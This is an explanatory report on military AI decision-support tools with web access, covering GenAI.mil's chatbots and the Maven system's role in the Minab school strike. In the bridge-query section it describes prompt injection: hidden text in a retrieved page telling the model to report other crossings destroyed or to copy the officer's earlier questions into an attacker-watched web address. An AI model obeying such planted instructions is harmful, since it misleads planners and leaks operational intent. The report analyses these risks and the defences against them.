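# AI decision-support systems with open-internet access in military operations: security and reliability

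## Decision-support systems and what an internet connection adds

A military decision-support system is software that collects and analyses information and may propose options, while a person makes the decision. Armed forces use or are developing such systems for supply, intelligence work, route planning and target selection. Many newer ones contain a large language model, an AI model trained on large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. Some also have open-internet access, which means they can read public websites and services while in use, and sometimes act on them. This access can give a planner current information, such as news that a bridge collapsed that morning. It also lets outsiders write some of what the planner reads, and can reveal to them what the planner wants to know.

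Decision-support systems are older than current AI. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, date the first ones to the 1970s, when they ran on decision trees that specialists wrote by hand. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. They sort newer systems by whether they describe a situation (the bridge stood on Monday), predict what will happen (the river will probably cover it by Friday) or recommend an action (take the northern road), though one system often does several of these. They also caution that the word "support" implies that the software helps, which it may not.

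Accounts differ on how widely militaries use AI decision-support systems. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study comparing the US Military Academy with the general public, reports that most military systems are still in research and development, though some are now in the field, and lists routing forces among their tasks. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), an analysis on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes decision-support systems as fully integrated into current armed conflicts. Both can be right if militaries rely heavily on a small number of fielded systems.

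### Weapons, decision aids and office chatbots

An autonomous weapon differs from a decision-support system in that it picks the target itself. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines it as a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat this definition as typical of the standard view and note that it covers weapons as old as landmines. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters from the early 1990s, arguably meets it too, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Governments have since agreed on similar wording. The chair of a UN expert group told a preparatory meeting for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting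 Parties to the Convention* on Certain Conventional Weapons that the group had adopted a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons by consensus on 4 September 2026.

MetaConstellation, a product of the US company Palantir, is a decision-support system that combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social-media posts. Wood and colleagues report Palantir's claim that users can question it in plain language. The Maven Smart System, which the US military uses for intelligence and targeting, is a similar system. Such software needs no warhead or motor. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that this matters for safety, because a decision-support system that mistakes a civilian for a fighter causes harm only when a person accepts the output and acts on it. An autonomous weapon that makes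 the same mistake will attack unless something stops it.

The line between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons can blur. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the US Patriot air-defence missile, which can fall on either side because it has both a manual mode and an "auto-fire" mode. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the US definition cover software that selects targets and directs force, as well as the drone or missile that strikes. The proposed definition keeps the test of operator intervention, so it would exclude a system whose user really does decide. Systems are harder to classify when a person still clicks "approve" but no longer makes the decision.

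A general-purpose office chatbot can summarise text without playing any part in a military operation. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) gave Microsoft Copilot a handbook, a passage from a handbook and a mission report to summarise, and it did well. But if an officer asks the same chatbot about a bridge and sends trucks based on the answer, the chatbot is doing decision support, whether or not anyone has tested it for that. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) warns that without clear limits, users will push all-purpose "battle buddy" products into tasks that nobody has validated. This concern applies fairly strongly to GenAI.mil, a platform that gives US military staff chatbots with web search.

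### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model on its own answers only from its training, without looking anything up. During training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well which word or piece of a word comes next in a text. It answers a question by producing a likely continuation piece by piece. Anything it produces about a particular bridge is based on texts from before training ended. The Copilot model that Johansson and Riihonen used had training data up to October 2023, so without a lookup it could not have reported a bridge that fell in 2024. When the training texts contained little about a subject, the model still writes fluently and may produce a hallucination, which is a statement presented as fact without support in the model's sources or in reality.

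The answers also vary. When Johansson and Riihonen repeated a conversation on another day, Copilot's list of military documents worth summarising had changed for no apparent reason. A range calculator gives the same output for the same input, which makes it much easier to test.

Retrieval-augmented generation lets a model use documents retrieved for each question. Software turns the question into a search, finds the documents that match best (by shared words or similar meaning) and adds passages from them to the model's input alongside the question. The model then writes its answer from the combined text. Its weights do not change, so an answer can be as current as the newest document without retraining. Engineers call this web grounding when the documents come from a web search.

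A model that uses retrieval can still hallucinate, because it can misread a passage, confuse two bridges on the same river or fill a gap from its training. Retrieval also creates a new weakness, because the officer's question and a stranger's web page reach the model as one run of text, and nothing inside the model reliably separates instructions from material it should only read. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing text in a page or document that the AI system follows as an instruction when it should treat it only as data. Data poisoning is a simpler attack, in which someone plants material so that an AI system learns or retrieves something false or harmful.

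### Five degrees of connection

"Connected to the internet" covers quite different arrangements. An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside. People carry data in by hand, so the system's information is no newer than the last delivery.

A system can instead retrieve from a curated internal library. Staff choose what goes in, such as engineers' surveys and reconnaissance reports, and can attach provenance to each item, which is a record of where it came from, when, and who handled it. The library may sit on a military network that spans many bases, so it isn't strictly air-gapped, but the public can't read it or write to it.

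Web search gives control over the documents to whoever publishes them and to the search engine that ranks them. Security labels can mislead users into trusting these documents. Impact Level 5 (IL5), a US defence authorisation for cloud services that handle sensitive but unclassified data, concerns how a service protects what its users put in. It does not guarantee that the web pages the service retrieves are true.

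A live social-media feed supplies posts often within minutes of an event and before anyone has checked them. Analysts have long used such posts for open-source intelligence, which is intelligence from publicly available material such as news, maps, social media and commercial imagery. When a live feed goes into an AI system, however, software may sort and summarise the posts before an analyst has looked at any of them.

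Finally, an agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions to complete a task. On the web, it might log in to a site, fill in a form, download a file or send a message. A false page can mislead any system that reads it, and hostile text may also cause an agent to take actions like these.

### One question, from officer to order

Suppose an officer planning a supply run asks a system with web search, "Is the bridge at town X passable?" The officer hasn't specified the weight of the vehicles, and a bridge that carries cars may not carry a loaded forty-tonne truck.

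The system turns the question into a search query and sends it to a search provider, so information leaves the system. A single query about one bridge reveals little, but ten queries about successive bridges on the same road come close to revealing the route. If the connection is lost, the search fails. With a clear error message, the officer knows to ask someone else. It is worse if the system falls back on its training data without warning and describes the bridge as it stood two years ago.

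The system then retrieves pages, which might include a local news item, a road-authority notice from last month, an old photograph reposted as new, and a page written by the enemy. These pages may be wrong because of honest error or age as well as deceit. Three pages that copy one post can look like three independent sources. A small town's bridge may also fall in a data void, a subject on which a search finds little reliable material, so a few pages can dominate the results. Retrieved pages can also contain hostile instructions. A line invisible to a human reader could direct the model to describe every other crossing as destroyed, or to copy the officer's earlier questions into a web address that the attacker monitors. If the system can open that address, it leaks information a second time.

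The model then writes a summary, which may shorten a page's report of "one lane open, light vehicles only, as of Tuesday" to "the bridge is open". The recommendation to send the convoy through town X usually retains even less of the doubt. Errors in this chain have physical effects only once the officer gives an order and the trucks move.

Four kinds of problem can arise in this sequence. Accuracy concerns whether the answer is true. Integrity concerns whether someone has tampered with the material or the system's behaviour. A planted page damages accuracy and integrity. Confidentiality concerns what outsiders learn, and availability concerns whether the system works when the officer needs it. For the bridge question, all four depend on how connected the system is to the internet.

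| Connection | Accuracy | Integrity: who could tamper | Confidentiality | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Bridge's state at the last delivery of data | Insiders, or whoever altered the data beforehand | Question stays on the system | Needs no outside link |
| Internal library | As fresh as the latest report on file | Anyone able to file or alter a document | Question stays on the military network | Needs the military network |
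| Web search | Possibly today's news, mixed with error | Anyone who can publish a page | Search provider receives the query | Needs the internet and the search service |
| Social-media feed | Minutes old, mostly unchecked | Anyone with an account | Platform may learn which places the system follows | Needs the platform and its permission |
| Agent on websites | As for web search, plus mistakes in its own actions | Anyone whose text the agent reads | Sites receive whatever the agent enters | Needs each site to work and to let it in |

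An internet connection gives a decision-support system fresher and wider information, but it also exposes the system to material and observers that the armed force doesn't control. As a hypothetical example, suppose an engineer filed a correct report on a bridge twenty days ago, and fighting has a 1 in 100 chance of closing any given bridge in the area each day. The chance that the report is now out of date is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If web search gets a bridge's condition wrong 10% of the time, the web looks like the better source.

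That comparison makes the web look more reliable than it is, though. One in ten is an average over all bridges, and an enemy who wants to divert a convoy will plant false information about the bridge the convoy needs, whereas errors in old records are unrelated to anyone's plans. It is probably sensible to use both sources and treat a disagreement between them as a reason to send a drone to look.

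### What the person has to be able to do

Somebody has to notice that disagreement and have the authority to act on it. Writers on military AI use "human-machine teaming" loosely, often for any arrangement in which people and software work together. The term is more useful if it means a division of work in which the person can check, correct and refuse what the machine proposes. This stricter meaning follows closely from Blanchard and Bruun's point about indirect harm. If a system's error hurts people only once a user acts on it, then safety depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output.

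In the bridge example, checking means the officer can open the pages behind the summary, see their dates, and compare them with information from outside the system. Correcting means the officer can enter "light vehicles only" and get a new route. Refusing takes authority and time. An officer with two minutes to spare and a superior who expects the software's route has a formal right to refuse but little practical ability to do so.

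Even when people have time to check a system's output, they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. This is one way people become what Nadibaidze and colleagues call "rubber stamps". Fluent prose may make the bias worse. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can mislead by presenting wrong information confidently. It recommends that operators train on a system's limits and, for lethal operations, pass examinations before they use it. The ICRC holds that the people using a system must comply with the law of war, and that the system cannot do so for them.

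Probasco and colleagues therefore ask what the person and the machine can do as a single system in a given setting. This affects red-teaming, in which people or programs test a system by attacking it or trying to make it fail. If a tester plants a false web page about a bridge, querying the model alone shows whether it repeats the false claim, but a test that includes an officer working in a hurry also shows whether the convoy would have been sent.

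## GenAI.mil: chatbots with web search for the US military

GenAI.mil is a website where US defence staff can use commercial chatbots for unclassified work. At least one of them, Google's Gemini, draws on web pages when it answers. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened the site on 9 December 2025 with Gemini alone. More than 3 million military personnel, civilian staff and contractors can log in from the department's unclassified network with a defence identity card.

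The launch surprised many Defense Department personnel. A pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on office computers, and a senior Army official quoted in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* recalled colleagues wondering whether an adversary had hacked them. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent a memo telling every member of the department to start using the tool immediately.

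On 31 August 2026 OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government joined Gemini on GenAI.mil. Work on the military version of ChatGPT had begun in February. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former defence official says the process was slow because the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) builds a separate computing environment for each model, while the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude is absent because the company insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which a federal judge ruled illegal in late August (Vincent, 2026).

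The number of GenAI.mil users has grown quickly. The total was almost 1.7 million at the start of July (Kelley, 2026). By 31 August, the Department of War had counted just over 1.7 million people who had ever used the site. In late September, more than 2 million people used it in a single week (Graham, 2026). If the last two counts are right, roughly 300,000 people tried it for the first time in the weeks after ChatGPT and Grok arrived.

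How much each person uses GenAI.mil is less clear. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). The number of prompts suggests much lighter use. CDO Magazine (2026) reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts between December and May, or about 44 prompts per person, which is two a week.

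### Office work and operational work

Most of the documented uses are office work. In GenAI.mil's first days, staff told DefenseScoop they used it for award packages, emails, memos and performance reviews. Officials quoted in Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) described a laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency who cut the time to draft work statements from weeks to hours. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), the senior research official Jacob Glassman recalled a short-staffed team that used the tool to write a report to Congress and called it their best in five years. These accounts describe speed and satisfaction, but none includes a count of mistakes. Glassman doubted there would be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains.

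Officials say the platform isn't meant for combat. Michael described its users as "the average employee" and not warfighters in Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East. Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov that they don't want anyone to use the site's models for combat, and OpenAI added that ChatGPT needs too much connectivity and computing power to be suitable for it. But the platform's promoters have encouraged some uses that fall between personnel forms and combat. Google Cloud (2025) listed "detailed risk assessments for operational planning" among the uses of Gemini at launch. An OpenAI official suggested that logisticians could draft transportation requirements with ChatGPT, which is close to the job of the officer who wants to know about a bridge.

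The best-documented operational example is an exercise plan. According to Military Times (2026), the Pentagon told Congress in May that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to write a complete exercise operations order for the region that US Southern Command covers. Nine writers finished it in six weeks, while a much larger staff would traditionally need six to nine months. A wrong road or fuel figure in an exercise order mostly wastes time. However, staffs use exercises to practise for war, and a corps that has learned to write orders this way will probably want to write real ones the same way. The public record has no clear case of a commander basing a real mission on an answer from GenAI.mil.

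Silas Schaeffer, a contractor at the Joint Personnel Recovery Agency, set up an agent on GenAI.mil to write a brief every morning on news about personnel recovery, the military's term for bringing back missing or captured people. *Improved but incomplete*, his review in DefenseScoop, shows how limited the platform's agents were in spring 2026. Users built more than 100,000 of them in April, but Schaeffer's could not email the brief, and it could draw only on public sources or files that a user had uploaded. A hostile web page could mislead such an agent but could not make it send a message.

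That limit may not last. In January, *A first look at GenAI.mil*, by Rugge and Schaeffer, two specialists in Marine Corps training, criticized the platform for having no application programming interface (API), a connection through which other software can send questions and receive answers. Without one, they wrote, staff could not link the platform to mission-planning software or logistics trackers. An API existed by the time of Schaeffer's later review, but it often failed to connect. A reliable API would let an answer pass into a planning tool without anybody opening the web pages it was based on.

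### What web search can and cannot fix

The main official argument for trusting these answers is that the chatbot can search the web. In *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) said that grounding Gemini in Google Search would make its outputs "reliable" and greatly reduce the risk of hallucination. The announcement gave no error rate with or without search.

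The claim is partly right, because web search can supply facts the model lacks. If a regulation on moving ammunition changed in March and the model's training data ends in January, the model will present the old rule as current unless it has search, which gives it a good chance of finding the new one. Search also helps with subjects the training data barely covered.

Web search doesn't correct errors in the pages it finds. If a news site reports that a bridge is open when it is closed, a model that repeats the report accurately gives a wrong answer. Because the answer has a source, it isn't a hallucination, so the measured hallucination rate could fall while the answers got worse.

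The model can also misread an accurate page, for instance by taking the date on which a site republished an article for the date of the event. Citations can be wrong independently of the answer. The model may link a sentence to a page that doesn't support it, or combine two pages into a claim that appears in neither. A link still helps users who open it, but otherwise it mainly makes the answer look checked. Researchers have measured how often commercial chatbots make such mistakes, and those rates are the natural way to judge whether a chatbot is "reliable".

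*Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) reports that Gemini's interface reminds users to double-check everything it provides, which is more cautious than the press release.

One defence official went to the opposite extreme from the press release, telling DefenseScoop that drawing on web data was "catastrophic for accuracy in any context". The official preferred the older approach, in which defence users or groups assembled their own documents for a model to search. That is a strong argument for questions about doctrine or regulations, because the military holds the authoritative text and the web has copies, some of them out of date. It is much weaker for questions about the outside world, because an internal library won't cover events such as a flood that morning. Switching off web search also leaves the user with unvetted material, because the model then relies on its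 training data, much of which came from the web, and can't show where a particular statement came from.

For internal questions, the platform now offers something closer to what the official preferred. In June 2026 the CDAO moved GAMECHANGER, the department's tool for searching its own policy documents, to GenAI.mil. Staff can also upload files for the model to work from. Users can therefore look up rules in the policy documents and use the web for news, provided they know which source the chatbot is drawing on.

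### Live search or a stored copy

The launch announcement named Google Search, which suggests that Gemini searches the live web. But the defence official told DefenseScoop that the model consulted cached copies of web pages by default and marked them with citations. A Google representative did not answer detailed questions but sent a document about how the company curates the program's index.

Google sells a product that fits this description, Web Grounding for Enterprise, which searches a subset of what Google Search covers. Google Cloud's *Web Grounding for Enterprise* recommends it for closely regulated customers, including the public sector. Google refreshes fast-changing content in the product's index every six hours and the whole index every 24 hours, though schedules can vary.

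Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* lists Web Grounding for Enterprise as an authorised feature at Impact Level 4, one step below GenAI.mil's level. Its instructions for turning off unauthorised features include how to disable ordinary Google Search grounding. The guidance doesn't describe GenAI.mil, though. As of September 2026, it still listed Google's agent-building tool as under review at Impact Level 4, months after GenAI.mil's users had built their 100,000 agents with it. Gemini on GenAI.mil most likely searches a restricted copy of the web that is some hours old, but neither Google nor the Pentagon has clearly confirmed this.

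The difference matters much more when a user is checking whether a bridge is still standing than when they are looking up a regulation. Suppose a local news site reports a bridge collapse at 8 a.m., an hour after the last refresh. The report would reach the index at about 1 p.m. if Google treats the site as fast-changing, and perhaps not until the next morning if it doesn't. Corrections would be subject to the same delay, so a false report could stay in the index for hours after its publisher withdrew it.

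A restricted index may keep out some junk. But Google selects its contents automatically to suit health, finance and public-sector customers as a group, so it may not include a small town's news site in a war zone. Google Cloud's *Configure grounding for Gemini Cloud Assist*, which concerns another Gemini product, warns that the restricted index might give lower-quality responses than full Google Search. If GenAI.mil does use that index, the Pentagon's announcement described a better search than the platform has.

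The two newer models may have no web search. At launch, the Department of War described ChatGPT Mil as offering chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (versions of the chatbot that users set up for particular tasks), with more features to follow. An official who spoke to Nextgov liked Gemini "for search functionality or scraping certain sources" and ChatGPT for text. This could mean that ChatGPT has no search, or only that its search is worse than Gemini's.

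| Model | Available since | Known sources beyond its training | Not settled in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government | 9 December 2025 | Web pages and uploaded files | Whether it searches the live web or a stored copy |
| ChatGPT Mil | 31 August 2026 | Uploaded files | Whether it can search the web |
| Grok for Government | 31 August 2026 | Saved projects and "playbooks" | Whether it can search the web or read posts on X |

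Users need to know which models can search the web before they compare answers. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* presents the three models as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion". If each model were wrong one time in ten and the errors were unrelated, all three would be wrong on only one question in a thousand. But models that retrieve the same false report will tend to make the same mistake. And if only Gemini can search, comparing answers can make matters worse. If a bridge collapsed after the other two models were trained, both will describe it as standing, and a user who trusts the majority will reject Gemini's correct answer.

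### The promised feed from X

Grok's main selling point for military users was access to social media. In December 2025, the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* promised "real‑time global insights from the X platform", Elon Musk's social network, and called this "a decisive information advantage". It targeted early 2026 for the first deployment.

Grok arrived on GenAI.mil at the end of August. The Department of War's launch release listed several reasoning modes, customisable workspaces, projects that persist between sessions and reusable playbooks. Its example uses were market research by acquisition staff and supply-chain management. The release no longer mentioned X, and it didn't mention web search either. Grok may still have the X feed, since a press release can leave out a feature, or the department may add it later. But the department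 left its most striking claim out of the launch announcement, so it probably hasn't delivered the feed yet, and it isn't safe to assume that Grok on GenAI.mil can read live posts.

A working feed would make the platform more useful but harder to use safely. Posts from people near a bridge could reach a planner hours before Google indexed any news site's report. But the posts would be unchecked, and the word "insights" implies that the model would summarise them. A one-line summary could easily omit that eighteen of twenty posts repeat the same photograph, which a user could see by reading the posts.

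### What Impact Level 5 covers

All three models are authorised at Impact Level 5, which Vincent describes as the highest level for systems that handle sensitive but unclassified data. Staff may therefore enter controlled unclassified information, such as an unpublished contract draft or maintenance schedule. However, Military Times reports that Navy guidance forbids entering personally identifiable information or protected health information on the site.

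The controls behind the label cover how data is stored and who can access it. Google Cloud's security standards for Gemini at this level require data to stay in agreed US locations, with a protected perimeter around sensitive storage. They also require checks on each user's identity and device, central logs of activity, and separation between the people who manage encryption keys and those who can decrypt the data. OpenAI and Google also promise not to train their public models on what defence staff type in.

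None of these controls checks whether an answer is true. The closest is Model Armor, a filter that Google requires partly to defend against prompt injection. Such a filter looks for hostile instructions, so it would not catch an ordinary article with a wrong date. Gemini can meet every requirement of Impact Level 5 and still send the convoy to the wrong place if it bases an answer about a bridge on such an article.

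The CDAO announcement made it easier to confuse security with reliability. It described the tools as "secure for operational use" because of their authorisation, and in the next sentence claimed that web search made their outputs reliable. A hurried reader could well take "secure" to cover the outputs too.

### Training and guidance

Early users complained mostly about the lack of instruction. A week after launch, people who spoke to DefenseScoop said that the Pentagon had banned uploading personal data but had issued no comprehensive guide or formal training. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use the tool until somebody explained which tasks it was for. A reservist who had drafted 60-day training plans with it found that they were passable but generic and lacked the military's doctrinal terms. Several people didn't know who could see their questions or whether the companies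 would train models on them.

The official who disliked the cached pages made the most important complaint about web search. Users could turn the feature off, the official said, but the average user had little experience with AI and would not know to look for the setting or understand how using cached pages affects an answer.

The Pentagon's account of the same week differs. The launch announcement promised free training for all employees, and Lopez's article of 10 December pointed readers to an online training page. Both accounts can be true, since someone ordered to use a new tool may not have heard of the training page.

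Officials have since provided more guidance and training. In June Michael said that the department had written out its policies clearly and that 50,000 people had signed up for training, with a waiting list for more. In July a CDAO officer taught sailors in Hawaii to build agents, and by September staff could take live or on-demand courses on each of the three models. The 50,000 sign-ups equal about 3% of the 1.5 million users Michael claimed at the time, and some of those people may not have finished the training. The figure may also leave out people who learned from the on-demand material. Neither Michael nor the September course announcement mentioned a required test or lessons on when to turn off web search.

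Michael also argued that using AI is "not that different" from using a web browser, where staff already follow rules about what they may search for. The comparison works for misconduct but not for accuracy. A browser shows users the page itself, with its publisher, date and often some sign of its quality, while a chatbot shows its own summary first and users have to make an effort to see the rest.

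Pressure to use the tool makes that effort less likely. Hegseth ordered everyone to adopt it, and the Navy gave its commands until 30 April to move to the platform. The Pentagon's chief data officer, Gavin Kliger, nevertheless told Nextgov in April that growth had been "organic" and that the department didn't prescribe how staff used AI. Glassman said the same month that staff were "pressurized to use it" while the war with Iran and the loss of colleagues to a resignation programme added to their work. Staff in that position have little time to open the links under a fluent answer, and good reason to accept it.

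## The Minab school strike: a closed system with old data

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles struck a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed about 157 people, most of them children. US target records still listed the site as military, although it had been a school for years and had its own website. Because the public web was correct, the strike has become an argument for checking military databases against open sources, even though the worry about GenAI.mil is that a web page will mislead military staff.

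### What the Maven Smart System does

US planners prepared the Iran campaign with the Maven Smart System, Palantir's intelligence and targeting software. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) traces Maven to a 2017 Pentagon project that used software to recognise objects in images (computer vision) and search drone footage for militants' hideouts. Maven now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other intelligence in a single display. A commander can pick a target, see which unit is best placed to strike it, and get a proposed plan that includes the direction of attack and the munition. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said commanders would otherwise have to consult eight or nine separate systems.

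Maven also contains a large language model. Palantir added Anthropic's Claude to its software in late 2024, but accounts differ on what Claude did. Albergotti (2026), in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that it scanned and summarised documents. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude did not directly create targets but helped to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. Klare, however, writes that the combined system could generate lists of targets by type, rank them by importance and produce new lists after each round of strikes. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* likewise reports that Maven suggested targets for the Iran campaign, issued coordinates and set priorities.

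These accounts are compatible if Claude read the documents while other parts of Maven did the ranking. This division of work would affect which errors to expect, because a language model can invent a fact, whereas a ranking program passes on whatever is in the record. Nobody has reported a hallucination in the Minab case.

More than 100,000 people now use Maven, up from about 50,000 in January, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Stanley credits the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. That figure doesn't measure accuracy. The White House called all the targets legitimate, but Klare notes that journalists documented wrecked civilian buildings. The New York Times counted damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare institutions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads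 US Central Command, replied that none of the damage except at Minab was connected to a US munition, according to an incident record by Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war.

Maven seems to have been closed to the public internet. The Washington Post reports that the US version used Claude to process classified information, and no public account describes anyone using Maven to search the web while preparing the target list. Officials have never published a full list of its sources, so some open-source intelligence may have reached it by other routes.

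### From database entry to missile strike

The school building was once part of a navy base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Satellite images that The New York Times examined show that the building was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field and blue and pink walls appeared. The Washington Post dates the dividing wall to 2015 and found a play area in Google Earth images from as early as 2017.

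The Defense Intelligence Agency's (DIA) coding still labelled the school building as a military target when Central Command received it. The exact label is less certain, since one of the Washington Post's sources said that the building was on file as a factory and another knew only of an arms depot in the same area. The DIA maintains a database of thousands of possible targets, each with a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping the entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that either the DIA itself or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for the Minab entry.

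At least one US military analyst had noticed the change as early as 2019 and wrote remarks about it in a system with no link to the main targeting database. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) relays this from Bloomberg, whose sources included officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. The remarks never reached the people who planned the strike.

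Those planners entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. On this account, Maven ranked a false entry from a trusted database near the top of a list, but it did not discover the school or mistake it for a base.

Several checks should have followed. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Legal advisers review each target, and a commander, usually of three-star rank, approves it. Albergotti's military sources said reviewers would also have looked over the targets 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something had seemed odd, normal practice was to use computer vision to compare older and newer images of the site. It isn't known whether anyone asked for that comparison.

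The databases contained notices that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them, according to CNN. Two of CNN's sources said the motive was "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the notices as repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Specialists in preventing civilian harm might also have caught the error, but Torpey reports that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such specialist anywhere in the department looked at the site.

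US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The strike on the school came on the first morning, while staff were phoning parents to collect their children. The provincial governor said it happened at about 10:45 a.m. local time, but an injured teacher and a father waiting at the door both remembered it as later, between about 11:15 and 11:30. The teacher said a second missile followed less than a minute after the first. Some witnesses counted three or more explosions.

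### How many people died

Estimates of the death toll rose for several days and later fell. A health official in Iran's parliament said rescuers could not at first identify about 40% of the bodies, which probably explains much of the variation. Airwars collected many of the early figures and built its own list of names. Other counts appear in news reports, including Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) and KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a reprint of a CNN article. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives a UN fact-finding mission's count.

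| Deaths | Origin of the figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Iranian state broadcaster, hours after the strike | Airwars |
| 149 students | Iran's education ministry, 1 March | Airwars |
| At least 168 | UN and Iranian officials, March | Livingstone |
| At least 175 | Iranian state media, March | Washington Post |
| 182 | Summary above a CNN article, with no source given | KSL |
| 156, including a fetus | Prosecutor of Minab County, 9 April | Airwars |
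| 157, including 123 children | UN fact-finding mission, September | EconoTimes |
| At least 157, including 123 children | Names gathered from many sources, as of 8 October | Airwars |

The most credible death toll is close to 157. The prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 after detailed investigations, and a government has little reason to understate the deaths an enemy caused. Airwars found independent sources for 152 of the prosecutor's 156 victims. The UN mission's total matches Airwars's exactly, though the two may have relied on some of the same lists.

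### Competing accounts of the cause

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so every account of the cause rests on anonymous officials or on evidence from outside the military. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial internal investigation had found US forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran two days later. Admiral Cooper said only that the attack on the school "correlated" with US strikes on the IRGC base.

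Investigators from outside Central Command submitted findings in April, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which summarises CNN's reporting. Officials then said they needed more time because the mistakes went back years. As of early July, nobody had ordered the broader DIA review that almost always follows a noteworthy strike. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. The elections were in November, and the report still does not appear to be public.

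On 11 March, The New York Times reported the preliminary finding that Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated DIA data. Investigators had considered whether AI was to blame, but officials thought that unlikely and saw the mistake as a human error common in wartime. They could not yet explain why nobody had double-checked the data.

A precedent from 1999 involved no modern AI. The CIA relied on old maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and the resulting airstrike killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

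A week after the preliminary finding, Albergotti's sources blamed the human analysts who build target lists. They said the analysts had overlooked changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make this error. AI software did handle the Minab record, and the error remained, but Albergotti has in mind a different use of AI, in which software compares images or searches public sources for every target. Planners do not seem to have used it that way.

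Bloomberg's investigation in September focused more on the software's role. In Torpey's summary, officials described three failures: bad intelligence, old satellite imagery and overreliance on Maven. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, although it isn't clear why. Bloomberg also reported that staff cuts had reduced civilian-harm teams across the department by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software.

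These accounts mostly explain different stages, so they conflict less than the headlines suggest. The false label came from people and databases, and probably predates Maven's language model by years. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that the site had probably been on a target list already. Removing Maven would therefore not have corrected the record. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and it may also have changed how carefully people checked the targets.

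Palantir's defence is also weaker than it sounds, because a program can work exactly as specified and still contribute to a disaster if its users believe it does something it doesn't. Here, users took the absence of a warning as a sign that the program had checked, which is an unusual form of automation bias.

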